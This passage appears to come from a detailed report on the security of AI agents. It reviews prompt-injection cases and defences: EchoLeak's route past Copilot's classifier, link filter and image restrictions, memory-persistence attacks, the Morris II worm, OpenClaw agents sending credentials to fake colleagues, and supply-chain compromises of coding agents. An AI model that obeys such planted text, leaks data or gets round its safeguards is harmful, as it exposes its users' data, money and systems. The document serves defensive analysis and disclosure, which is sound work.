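| Coding agent with network access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft of code and keys, damaged files, harmful software |

The rules give different results for the mail sorter. It passes Willison's test because it can't send data out, but a stranger's email could still make it delete a bank's fraud warning. It fails Meta's test because it can change the mailbox.

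The summariser passes both tests if the software displays its summary as plain text and loads no images or links. A stranger can still distort what the user learns. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome. That seems too lenient if an accountant reads in the summary that the finance director has approved a forged invoice.

The web researcher is safest when it runs in a browser that is not logged in to anything. OpenAI offered a "logged out mode" with its Atlas browser in October 2025 and recommended it for tasks that do not need the user's accounts. The coding agent could meet Meta's rule if it read only material from known authors inside the company, but then it could not use most of the public documentation and software that programmers use.

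*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of hidden malicious rules in agents, reaches a similar ranking. It finds that a compromised model limited to chat can mislead its user or persuade them to disclose something. If the model has tools but works in an isolated, disposable workspace, it can destroy that workspace, but someone can restore it. The same model could do far more damage with command-line access and cloud credentials.

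### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered harms that his own test left out. On further thought, he found a mistake in Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data or systems, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

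Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it is private. An agent without sensitive access may write and communicate freely only where the results cannot seriously hurt its user, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. A developer can no longer just check whether an agent holds private data. An agent that posts to a company's public blog may hold none, yet the blog is a sensitive system if a false announcement could ruin the company. Someone has to judge this for every tool, and if they wrongly decide that a tool isn't sensitive, a dangerous agent appears to satisfy the rule.

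As Meta acknowledges, following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, like the one that cost Summer Yue her emails.

### Why few useful agents meet either rule

Much of the work people give a personal agent, such as answering mail with details from private files, needs all three properties in Meta's rule. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, finds that OpenClaw meets all three conditions of the trifecta and describes this as a property of its architecture. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

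Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest condition to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, gives an idea of what users give up. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, which carries out long investigations online. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from taking actions that conflict with its protections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it "not necessary for most users" and recommends it for people who face advanced threats.

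These restrictions apply whatever the model does, so they are stronger than a filter. But hostile text in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that data may still leak through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features. Willison concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined data thief.

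Companies can apply such limits to their own agents. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a filter that removes any set of permissions that would complete the trifecta. An agent whose task requires the whole set then needs human approval, which is Meta's other option.

Approval works badly when requests are frequent. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test with 1,053 paid developers who were using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these commands. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but with a refusal rate this low, routine approval can hardly count as reliable supervision. Meta itself warned that users may confirm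 a request blindly. It also admitted that the rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents working in the background, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Memory that carries an attack into later sessions

Meta's rule counts an agent's access within one session. But many agents keep notes about their users' preferences and past work and load them into later sessions. If hostile text makes an agent save a false note, the note remains after the session ends, and the agent may later treat it as something its user wanted.

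*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested this in two phases. An agent first read outside content containing a rule that would apply only during a certain kind of task. Later, the researchers gave the agent an ordinary request of that kind, with nothing malicious in it. They used four situations:

| The user's later request | What the stored rule added |
|---|---|
| Send an email | A copy to another account |
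| Create a calendar event | An invitation to another account |
| Edit a personal document | A copy of the content in a shared document |
| Fill in a form | Extra personal information |

An attack like this can get round a rule applied to each session separately. In one session, an agent with no private data browses the web and saves notes. In another, it handles private mail and reads nothing from outsiders. Each session seems to meet the Rule of Two, but the notes bring a stranger's text into the session with the private mail. The rule can still work if developers treat as untrusted any note the agent wrote after reading untrusted content. Meta's post does not discuss stored memory, and Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged.

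*ASTELD* warns that an attacker could get an OpenClaw agent to alter the files that hold its memory and personality, so that the attack survives a restart. Installing a better model would not remove the altered text either, so the owner would have to find and delete it.

Persistence is one of seven stages that *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare prompt injection with ordinary malicious software. Other stages include gaining entry, overcoming the model's safety training and spreading to further systems. The paper reviews 36 studies and incidents and finds that early attacks went through about three stages and recent ones as many as five. The number of attacks with four or more stages is given as at least 21 in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction, so the trend is more reliable than the exact count.

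### Spread from one agent to another

An agent that can send messages can also spread an attack. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The best-known early example, the Morris worm, spread across the internet within hours in 1988. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II.

Their worm was a piece of text that made a model repeat it. They wrote the general form as follows:

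G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

Here G is the model, x is the hostile text, w and y are the text around it, and ‖ joins pieces of text in order. The output contains a harmful result, called the payload, and a new copy of x. If the assistant sends that output to someone whose assistant reads it, the process can repeat.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated two ways for hostile text in an email to spread without the user clicking on anything. In the first, the email entered a database of old messages that the assistant searched when drafting replies. It had no effect until a later email caused the assistant to retrieve it. The reply then carried personal data and a copy of the hostile text to the next person. In the second, hostile text inside an image made the assistant forward the message immediately, which filled inboxes with spam.

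The researchers tested the worm on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, using their own emails and an assistant they had written themselves, all on simulated machines on their laptops. The study showed that such a worm was possible, but not that it could have spread through the commercial email products of 2024. Today's models are also much harder to deceive with familiar commands. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports similar spread through stored files between different agent programs that people actually use, although only in controlled experiments.

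Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on the network as well as the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an older epidemic model of computer viruses by Kephart and White, in which an infection persists only if machines contact each other often enough for it to spread faster than it is cured. Even a slow infection can persist in networks where a few members have very many connections. The 2026 paper also examined 15 academic designs for teams of trading agents and found that 10 of them pass free text between agents, which gives hostile text a route from one agent to the next.

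This kind of spread also weakens one of Meta's suggestions, that Email-Bot read mail only from close friends. If a friend's assistant has been deceived, its messages come from the friend's real address, so Email-Bot would accept them as trusted.

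## Attacks that arrive by email

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in front of that person's assistant, whereas a hostile web page affects an agent only if the agent visits it. The sender also chooses the display name, the subject line and all of the text. According to Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), many businesses now connect agents directly to the inbox to sort mail, look up internal data and answer messages. The inbox was already the place most exposed to phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords, data or money.

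A mailbox holds contracts, invoices and years of private correspondence. It often gives access to other accounts too, because many online services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent that can read the mailbox can read those links. If it can also reply, it can pass on what it finds, and its messages come from the user's real address.

Email can also carry text that its recipient never sees. Many messages use HTML, the formatting language of web pages. The mail program may display only part of such a message, while a model may receive all of it. Mail filters traditionally look for dangerous attachments, suspicious links and senders with a bad record, so they have little to detect in a message that contains only text.

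### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim published its own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). When an employee asked a question, Copilot could search that person's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites. Only employees could question Copilot, but the mailbox it searched also held messages from outsiders.

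The researchers wrote an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve when the user asked about any of several ordinary workplace subjects. The user did not have to open it. After retrieving the email, Copilot followed the instructions inside to pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software tried to load the image, it sent the data to the researchers' server. Anything in the context window could leak this way, including earlier conversation and retrieved documents.

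Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim never clicks on anything, though the victim did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent mail or find information about a project.

Microsoft had installed several safeguards, and the researchers got past all of them:

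- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The web page that displayed the answers could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other sites on request.
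- Copilot normally named the sources of its answers. The email persuaded it to leave that email out, so the user had no obvious way to trace what had happened.

The link filter and the list of approved addresses were conventional software, and Microsoft could close the gaps in them. Detecting injected instructions with the classifier was harder. Ravia conceded that the instructions could easily pass for a normal request to a colleague, and wrote that few good collections of real injections existed for training such classifiers. He compared the email to a program with few permissions that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

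Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 ("high"). According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, both scores are for an attack that needs no account and no help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also judged that the flaw let an attacker cross from one protected system into another and alter some data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, and recorded no exploitation.

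Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published the advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. Microsoft told Aim that no customers had been affected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's statement that no attackers had reached sensitive user data. That assurance comes mainly from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to check. According to Aim, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, so customers were exposed for about four months after Aim's report with no way to protect themselves.

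Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, though Aim also sells protection against such attacks. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it and described it as an extended version of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Both views can be right, because many of the earlier attacks needed the user to click a link or point the chatbot at a hostile page. Reddy and Gujral went further than Aim and called EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use, but the only people known to have used the attack were the researchers who reported it.

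In October 2025, after that repair, Microsoft disclosed another flaw of this type in Copilot. It could reveal information to an outsider who had no account, without any action by the user. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same severity score of 9.3, an official fix and no exploitation.

### Two findings on OpenClaw

In June 2026, the security companies Imperva and Varonis published separate research on OpenClaw, an agent that can hold far broader permissions than Copilot had. Imperva found a software flaw that OpenClaw's developers could patch. Varonis found that the agent would give out credentials in response to a polite request.

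Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack that arrived through a messaging service rather than email but exploited the same confusion between data and instructions. OpenClaw marked text from the web as untrusted before passing it to the model, but it inserted the name on a shared contact directly into the prompt without marking it. The researchers put instructions in that name. The user's screen showed only the beginning of the name, so a user who forwarded the contact to the assistant and asked about it would not have noticed anything odd.

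In a test with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent downloaded and ran a program from the researchers' server. The program only created an empty file to show that it had run. The attack also worked through digital business cards and the label on a shared map location. Instructions hidden in a picture failed, and Imperva suspects this is because developers have trained models on many examples of that trick. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that a model resisted familiar hidden commands far better than false data.

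OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 moved these names and labels into a separate channel for untrusted information. This only helps if the model treats that channel differently, and marking it as untrusted can't guarantee that. Imperva saw similar handling of contacts and locations in other personal assistants, which it did not name.

Varonis needed no flaw of this kind. Its researchers set up an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy and connected it to a Gmail inbox filled with invented business mail and fake secrets. They then ran four phishing tests using Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Hacker News (2026) gave these results:

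| Pretext of the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A "team lead", writing from an outside Gmail address, needs access to a test system during an emergency | Sent cloud access keys, database connection details and server credentials |
| A routine request for the weekly customer list, supposedly for a presentation | Sent records of 247 customers, including contacts and contract values |
| A gift-card offer on a phishing page | Interacted with the page but withheld real credentials and eventually flagged it; blocked it outright under stricter instructions |
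| A supposed timesheet app asks for permission to use the account | Checked where the request led, judged it suspicious and stopped |

Both leaks happened even though the agent was instructed to verify senders first. The software did not enforce this by blocking replies until the agent had verified the sender. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini about sending data to outside websites, but both models were fooled by the supposed colleagues.

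Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and reserves "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in data. Under a broader definition both are prompt injection, but the difference matters for defence. A filter that searches for invisible text or for orders addressed to an AI would miss an email like the supposed team lead's, which contains neither. Real colleagues sometimes need credentials in an emergency, so the wording of the request may be acceptable, and the agent has to verify who is asking.

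The Hacker News also described five identity flaws in the ordinary code that connects OpenClaw to services such as Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. Owners could give the agent a list of people allowed to direct it, but the software looked those people up by display name, so an outsider could change their display name to match someone on the list. OpenClaw was able to patch all five flaws because code can check a permanent account number instead. An agent deciding whether an email really comes from the team lead may not have a check that is as simple and reliable for every message.

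Varonis's four tests of an agent it built show what can happen, but not how often such emails succeed. Varonis sells data security, so it benefits from alarming results. Its conclusion that the agent spots bad links better than many people but has worse social judgement also goes beyond the tests, because only the agent took part. The failures are still hard to dismiss because the emails were so ordinary. Varonis recommended, among other things, requiring approval before an agent first writes to an unfamiliar address. That rule could have stopped both leaks, however convincing the emails were, if the person approving the message noticed the problem.

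### The Dutch data protection authority's warning

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had the strictest response to these risks, telling users and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data because of the danger of data breaches and stolen accounts. According to TechRadar, the advice covered experimental agents like OpenClaw in general, and the authority was concerned that they combine broad access to the user's computer with an immature security model.

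The warning was advice, not a ban, but a user who follows it literally could not give OpenClaw the inbox it was supposed to manage, because almost any working mailbox contains sensitive data about its owner and the people who have written to them. The user could still run OpenClaw on a separate machine with an account created for the purpose. Patching the flaw that Imperva found would not resolve the authority's objection, because an updated agent would still have broad access.

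### Hidden text aimed at spam filters

Most of the hidden text that criminals put in email targets AI security tools rather than AI agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the prompt injections their company had seen in real attacks were meant to deceive such tools. Their employer, Sublime Security, sells email protection and sees a large amount of hostile mail. In these attacks, the criminal wants an AI filter to classify a phishing email as harmless so that it reaches a person, who is then robbed. The filter doesn't need the user's permissions for this to work.

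In a typical example, a message sent on 6 September 2025 claimed to contain an invoice from Booking.com and included hidden instructions for any language model reading it to classify the email as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. The security firm StrongestLayer found the message.

Other criminals hide innocent text in the message, such as part of a newsletter, rather than instructions to the filter, so that the message as a whole looks less suspicious. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the count in its title to Barracuda, another seller of email security. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, says that the emails got past AI filters and harmed people, but there is little other evidence that they did. A researcher who had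 found dozens of similar messages told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Sublime Security says that the method can influence a filter if the other signs of fraud are weak enough, but its own product caught the example it published.

Microsoft's experience suggests that such attacks are hard to count accurately. Its researchers built a detector for invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to a language model. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales repeatedly triggered the first version because they contain the same characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, the detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily detections peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and remained high until mid-May, with a pause every weekend.

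The researchers found no instructions to an AI in the sample they examined, although the emails could easily have been reported as a huge wave of attacks on AI assistants. The emails advertised business loans to people, and the senders had put one invisible character in the middle of words like "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. Microsoft (2026) reported that other layers of its protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, had flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

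### Phishing mail aimed at assistants

By the second half of 2026, there was better evidence that criminals were also interested in assistants. On 13 August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools are evidence of intent but not of successful use, and sellers of criminal software have reasons to exaggerate what it can do.

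In July 2025, Barracuda claimed to have found malicious prompts inside ordinary-looking emails (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). On 7 October 2026 it described a campaign in more detail. Each message had two targets, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026). The recipient was sent an attachment and the password to open it, because password protection makes it difficult for security software to look inside. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. The email also contained hidden text aimed at the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent and persuade them to open it.

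This attack could make even a read-only summariser recommend the wrong email. The sample also appeared legitimate by the standards of conventional filters, because it came from a public-sector domain and had the same sender and recipient address.

Barracuda found the hidden instructions in real emails, but described only what they could make an assistant do. Mascellino reported no assistant that had obeyed them and no victim who had lost money, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text asked the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then pay the attacker, but there was no report that anyone had.

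An attacker may not need hidden text to distort a summary. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported that a fabricated email exchange had misled an AI summariser (*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*). Fraudsters already use such exchanges to convince people that someone else has approved a payment.

### The invoice fraud of 22 October 2026

The clearest example of criminals trying to make an email agent take an action comes from Sublime Security. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails the company observed on 22 October 2026, which impersonated the chief executives or co-founders of the targeted companies. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and included an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. A false reply chain made the invoice look like part of an existing conversation, and a 10%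 discount that was about to expire put pressure on the recipient to pay quickly.

The recipient could not see the instruction to the agent, which was to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an address that appeared to belong to the target company's accounts-payable department. The attackers seem to have researched each company beforehand, because the address included a variation of the controller's username.

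Asking the agent to forward an invoice is more modest than asking it to steal a file, but some defences would be worse at stopping it. If the address really was internal, a rule against sending mail to outsiders would not help, because the invoice would never leave the company. The agent would also need no access to private data beyond the email itself. But the invoice would arrive from the financial controller's real mailbox, which might be enough for an employee or an automated system to accept it.

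Sublime tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the invoice, that any company's agent did so outside the tests, or that anyone paid. He predicts that the method will spread, as other tricks did once they had proved profitable, but this assumes a success that nobody has yet documented.

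Sublime Security has a commercial interest in the case. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists an announcement on 21 October about stopping email prompt injection, the day before the company observed the fraud, and the report on the fraud five days later. The timing is a reason to be careful about how important the emails were, though not to doubt that they were real. A further reason for care is that the company had written in June that almost all the injections it saw were aimed at security tools.

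Ordinary invoice fraud is happening on a much larger scale. In early August, Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated executives and asked accounts-payable departments to pay invoices of nearly $50,000, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*. About 88% of the targets were American. The attackers appear to have used AI to write more convincing messages, but they were still trying to deceive people.

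Some attacks may have succeeded even though no victims have been confirmed among agents' users. Email-security companies usually inspect a message before the agent reads it, so they can count attempts without seeing what the agent does next. If an assistant forwarded a false invoice and somebody paid it, the company that lost the money might record it as ordinary invoice fraud and never check the assistant's tool calls. The counts also rely on signs such as invisible characters or instructions addressed to an AI. The email that obtained credentials from Varonis' agent was just a request from a supposed colleague, and a security company would probably classify a similar email in a real attack as ordinary phishing.

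## Attacks through code repositories and connected accounts

Attacks on programmers' tools have confirmed victims, unlike attacks on email agents so far. They are also better documented, because investigators can compare altered software with the original file by file, and several of the companies involved have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### Why coding agents are exposed

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. On a public site such as GitHub, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which is a bug report or request, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Most projects also depend on packages, pieces of software that other people maintain. A coding agent has to read all of this material to be useful, and strangers wrote much of it.

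The agent also has to run commands, for example to install a package or test a change. The keys it can reach on a programmer's own computer often include those to production systems, which serve real customers.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, has reported several weaknesses of this kind in its coding tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a malicious file could inject instructions into two of its assistants if the user had a chat open and deliberately accessed the file. The assistants could then run some commands without asking for confirmation. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a simpler attack that did not require deceiving the model. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

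Many projects also run agents unattended. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's routine jobs on temporary computers, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue. Projects often use the same service to build and publish new versions of their software, which requires a publishing token, a credential for releasing software in the project's name. An agent that reads strangers' issues may therefore run on the same service that holds this token.

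Anyone who gets hold of a publishing token can send code to everyone who installs the software. Programmers download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript, and their tools often fetch new versions automatically. The programs they build may also have many users. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* linked a leak affecting more than 2,500 organisations to LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models from different suppliers. The breach involved a tampered security scanner, and an organisation could lose its cloud keys just by installing the package.

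### Amazon Q: a hostile prompt in an official release

In July 2025, an intruder added a "wiper" prompt to Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, to try to make it destroy data. Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The prompt went out to users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

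AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the intrusion to a GitHub token in the system that built the extension. The token had overly broad permissions, and the intruder used it to add code to the public repository. The next release automatically included that code. The code reached users' computers but failed to run because of a syntax error, and AWS concluded that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version.

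Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions since its launch. AWS's bulletin does not give a number for the tampered version.

A mistake in the malicious code, not the defences against prompt injection, prevented the damage. Most of those defences try to make a model less likely to follow instructions in text from outside. This prompt arrived inside the supplier's own software, so the assistant would probably have treated it as trusted.

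### Nx: malware that looked for AI tools

Nx is a popular tool for building and testing large software projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed for four hours. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report 4.6 million weekly Nx downloads in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, gives about 6 million weekly installs.

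The attackers put a command in the title of a pull request, and an automated check in Nx's repository ran it. This let them obtain a GitHub token and then the token for publishing on npm. This step involved no language model. As in SQL injection, the flaw was in ordinary code that treated data as a command, and the Nx team could fix that code. According to BeyondMachines, the flaw was five days old.

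An old setting made the flaw much more serious. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for automated jobs in new repositories, but it did not change existing ones. Nx's repository still gave those jobs read and write access. Strumpflohner also identified a critical mistake in the team's design, which let anyone who gained access to the repository publish to npm.

Once installed, the malicious packages searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They also tried to use any AI tools they found, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. They then uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. The security firm Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of working credentials for cloud services and npm, and about 20,000 leaked files. Some victims received the new version automatically through an Nx extension for a popular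 code editor.

According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens two days after the theft to log in to victims' accounts and make some of their private repositories public.

Gooding and colleagues called this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to abuse AI command-line tools. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people then install. But the AI tools may not have made much difference, because the malware was already running with the victim's permissions and could search files by itself. Strumpflohner reports only that the malware "attempted" to use the tools, not what they found. The case is stronger evidence that criminals now consider installed agents useful than that agents caused the losses.

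Nx has since replaced its stored publishing token with a verified connection between its repository and npm, and a person must approve each release with a second form of identification. Jobs that outside contributors start also need approval. The malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's genuine releases carry, which helped the team recognise them, but npm still let people install them.

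### Cline: an agent that sorted strangers' bug reports

On 21 December 2025, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue on GitHub and could run commands while analysing it. Any GitHub user could open an issue, so a stranger could put instructions in the title and get Claude to carry them out, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

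Cline had set seemingly sensible limits on the agent's permissions in the issue-sorting job. The agent could read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, the job shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions every night. Someone who controlled the issue-sorting job could use that storage to interfere with the publishing job and reach its tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, and Cline did nothing about it until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline did not notice the mistake because the management page it checked showed no active tokens.

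On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

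Cline compared the altered package with the previous release and found no other significant change. It reported that nobody had taken users' data and described OpenClaw as a legitimate program that posed no security risk. The last claim is too strong, since OpenClaw's own documentation warns that no set-up is perfectly secure. The package only installed OpenClaw and did not connect it to anyone's accounts, but whoever held the token could have distributed something much worse.

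Cline explains how the issue-sorting agent could have exposed the token, but does not say outright that the person who used the token got it this way. The timing makes that likely.

Cline has removed its AI issue-sorting jobs and no longer uses long-lived npm tokens. It plans to make any future automation of this kind read-only, with no command-line access. The company wrote that giving a model command-line access while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

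### "Comment and Control"

Other companies' agents had the same weakness. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on agents from three companies, all of which confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

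| Agent | Where the hostile text was | Result | Company's response | Reward to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Ran commands and revealed credentials | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Revealed a key for a paid service | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | $1,337 |
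| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Searched for secrets and got past the network firewall | Called it a known limitation of the design | $500 |

The Anthropic and Google agents started work automatically when the hostile text arrived, but somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot first. This was a research demonstration, and SecurityWeek does not report any victims.

The attacks sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub itself, for example in a comment or a log. A firewall could not block GitHub, because the agents needed it for their work. GitHub had also added three layers of runtime protection to Copilot, and the researchers got past all of them.

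Guan criticized Google's repair because the new instructions left the agent with the same tools, so an attacker would only need to overcome some extra text. He thought the attack would still work in principle against Anthropic's fix if it were worded differently, though he did not attempt a complete bypass of that fix. He would have preferred to apply the principle of least privilege and give a security-review agent only the tools that a review requires. He also expected the same problem in any agent that handles untrusted input and has access to tools and secrets, including agents for email and workplace chat.

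### The disclosures of July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from a company that sells AI security, also counted four teams. The two accounts between them describe these findings from that month:

- **Claude for Chrome:** The company Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could imitate a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks. Claude could then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, and would do so silently if the user had allowed it to act without asking.
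- **AWS's Kiro:** Hidden text on a web page made this coding agent rewrite its own settings and launch a tool server that belonged to the attacker.
- **Cursor, without a click:** Researchers found two flaws in this AI code editor that let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.
- **Cursor, through a link:** A user who clicked to review a pull request could instead set off code outside the editor's sandbox. The flaw still worked in version 3.9.8.

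In each case whose workings are described here, the software used the user's permissions for something the user had not requested, because it did not properly check where the request came from. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, and it is close to the single cause that Chu found behind attacks on agents' tools. Adversa AI concluded more narrowly that the entry point was always "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran". That does not fit Claude for Chrome, where the attacker's code was running in the browser and the extension mistook a forged click for a real one.

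A browser extension can check whether a click is genuine, so conventional code should be able to fix the flaw in Claude for Chrome. No such check exists for the text that deceived Kiro, but AWS could keep a deceived Kiro from giving itself new tools by preventing it from changing the settings that determine which tools it has.

### Tokens stolen from Drift

An attacker can also steal the access tokens that an AI service stores for its customers, without manipulating the model. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies use Drift to talk to visitors on their websites. Customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept client records, and some had also connected it to email.

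Intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, which could lead to further thefts from the same companies. Google's investigators believe the intruders' main purpose was to find these passwords and keys.

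On 9 August, the intruders also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and this limit kept the intruders out of other mailboxes at the same companies.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, from March to June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The intruder later entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system, or why it had stored the tokens in the cloud environment.

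Customers learned about the theft slowly. On 20 August, Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention that tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the existing tokens that day. Google published its warning on 26 August and two days later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

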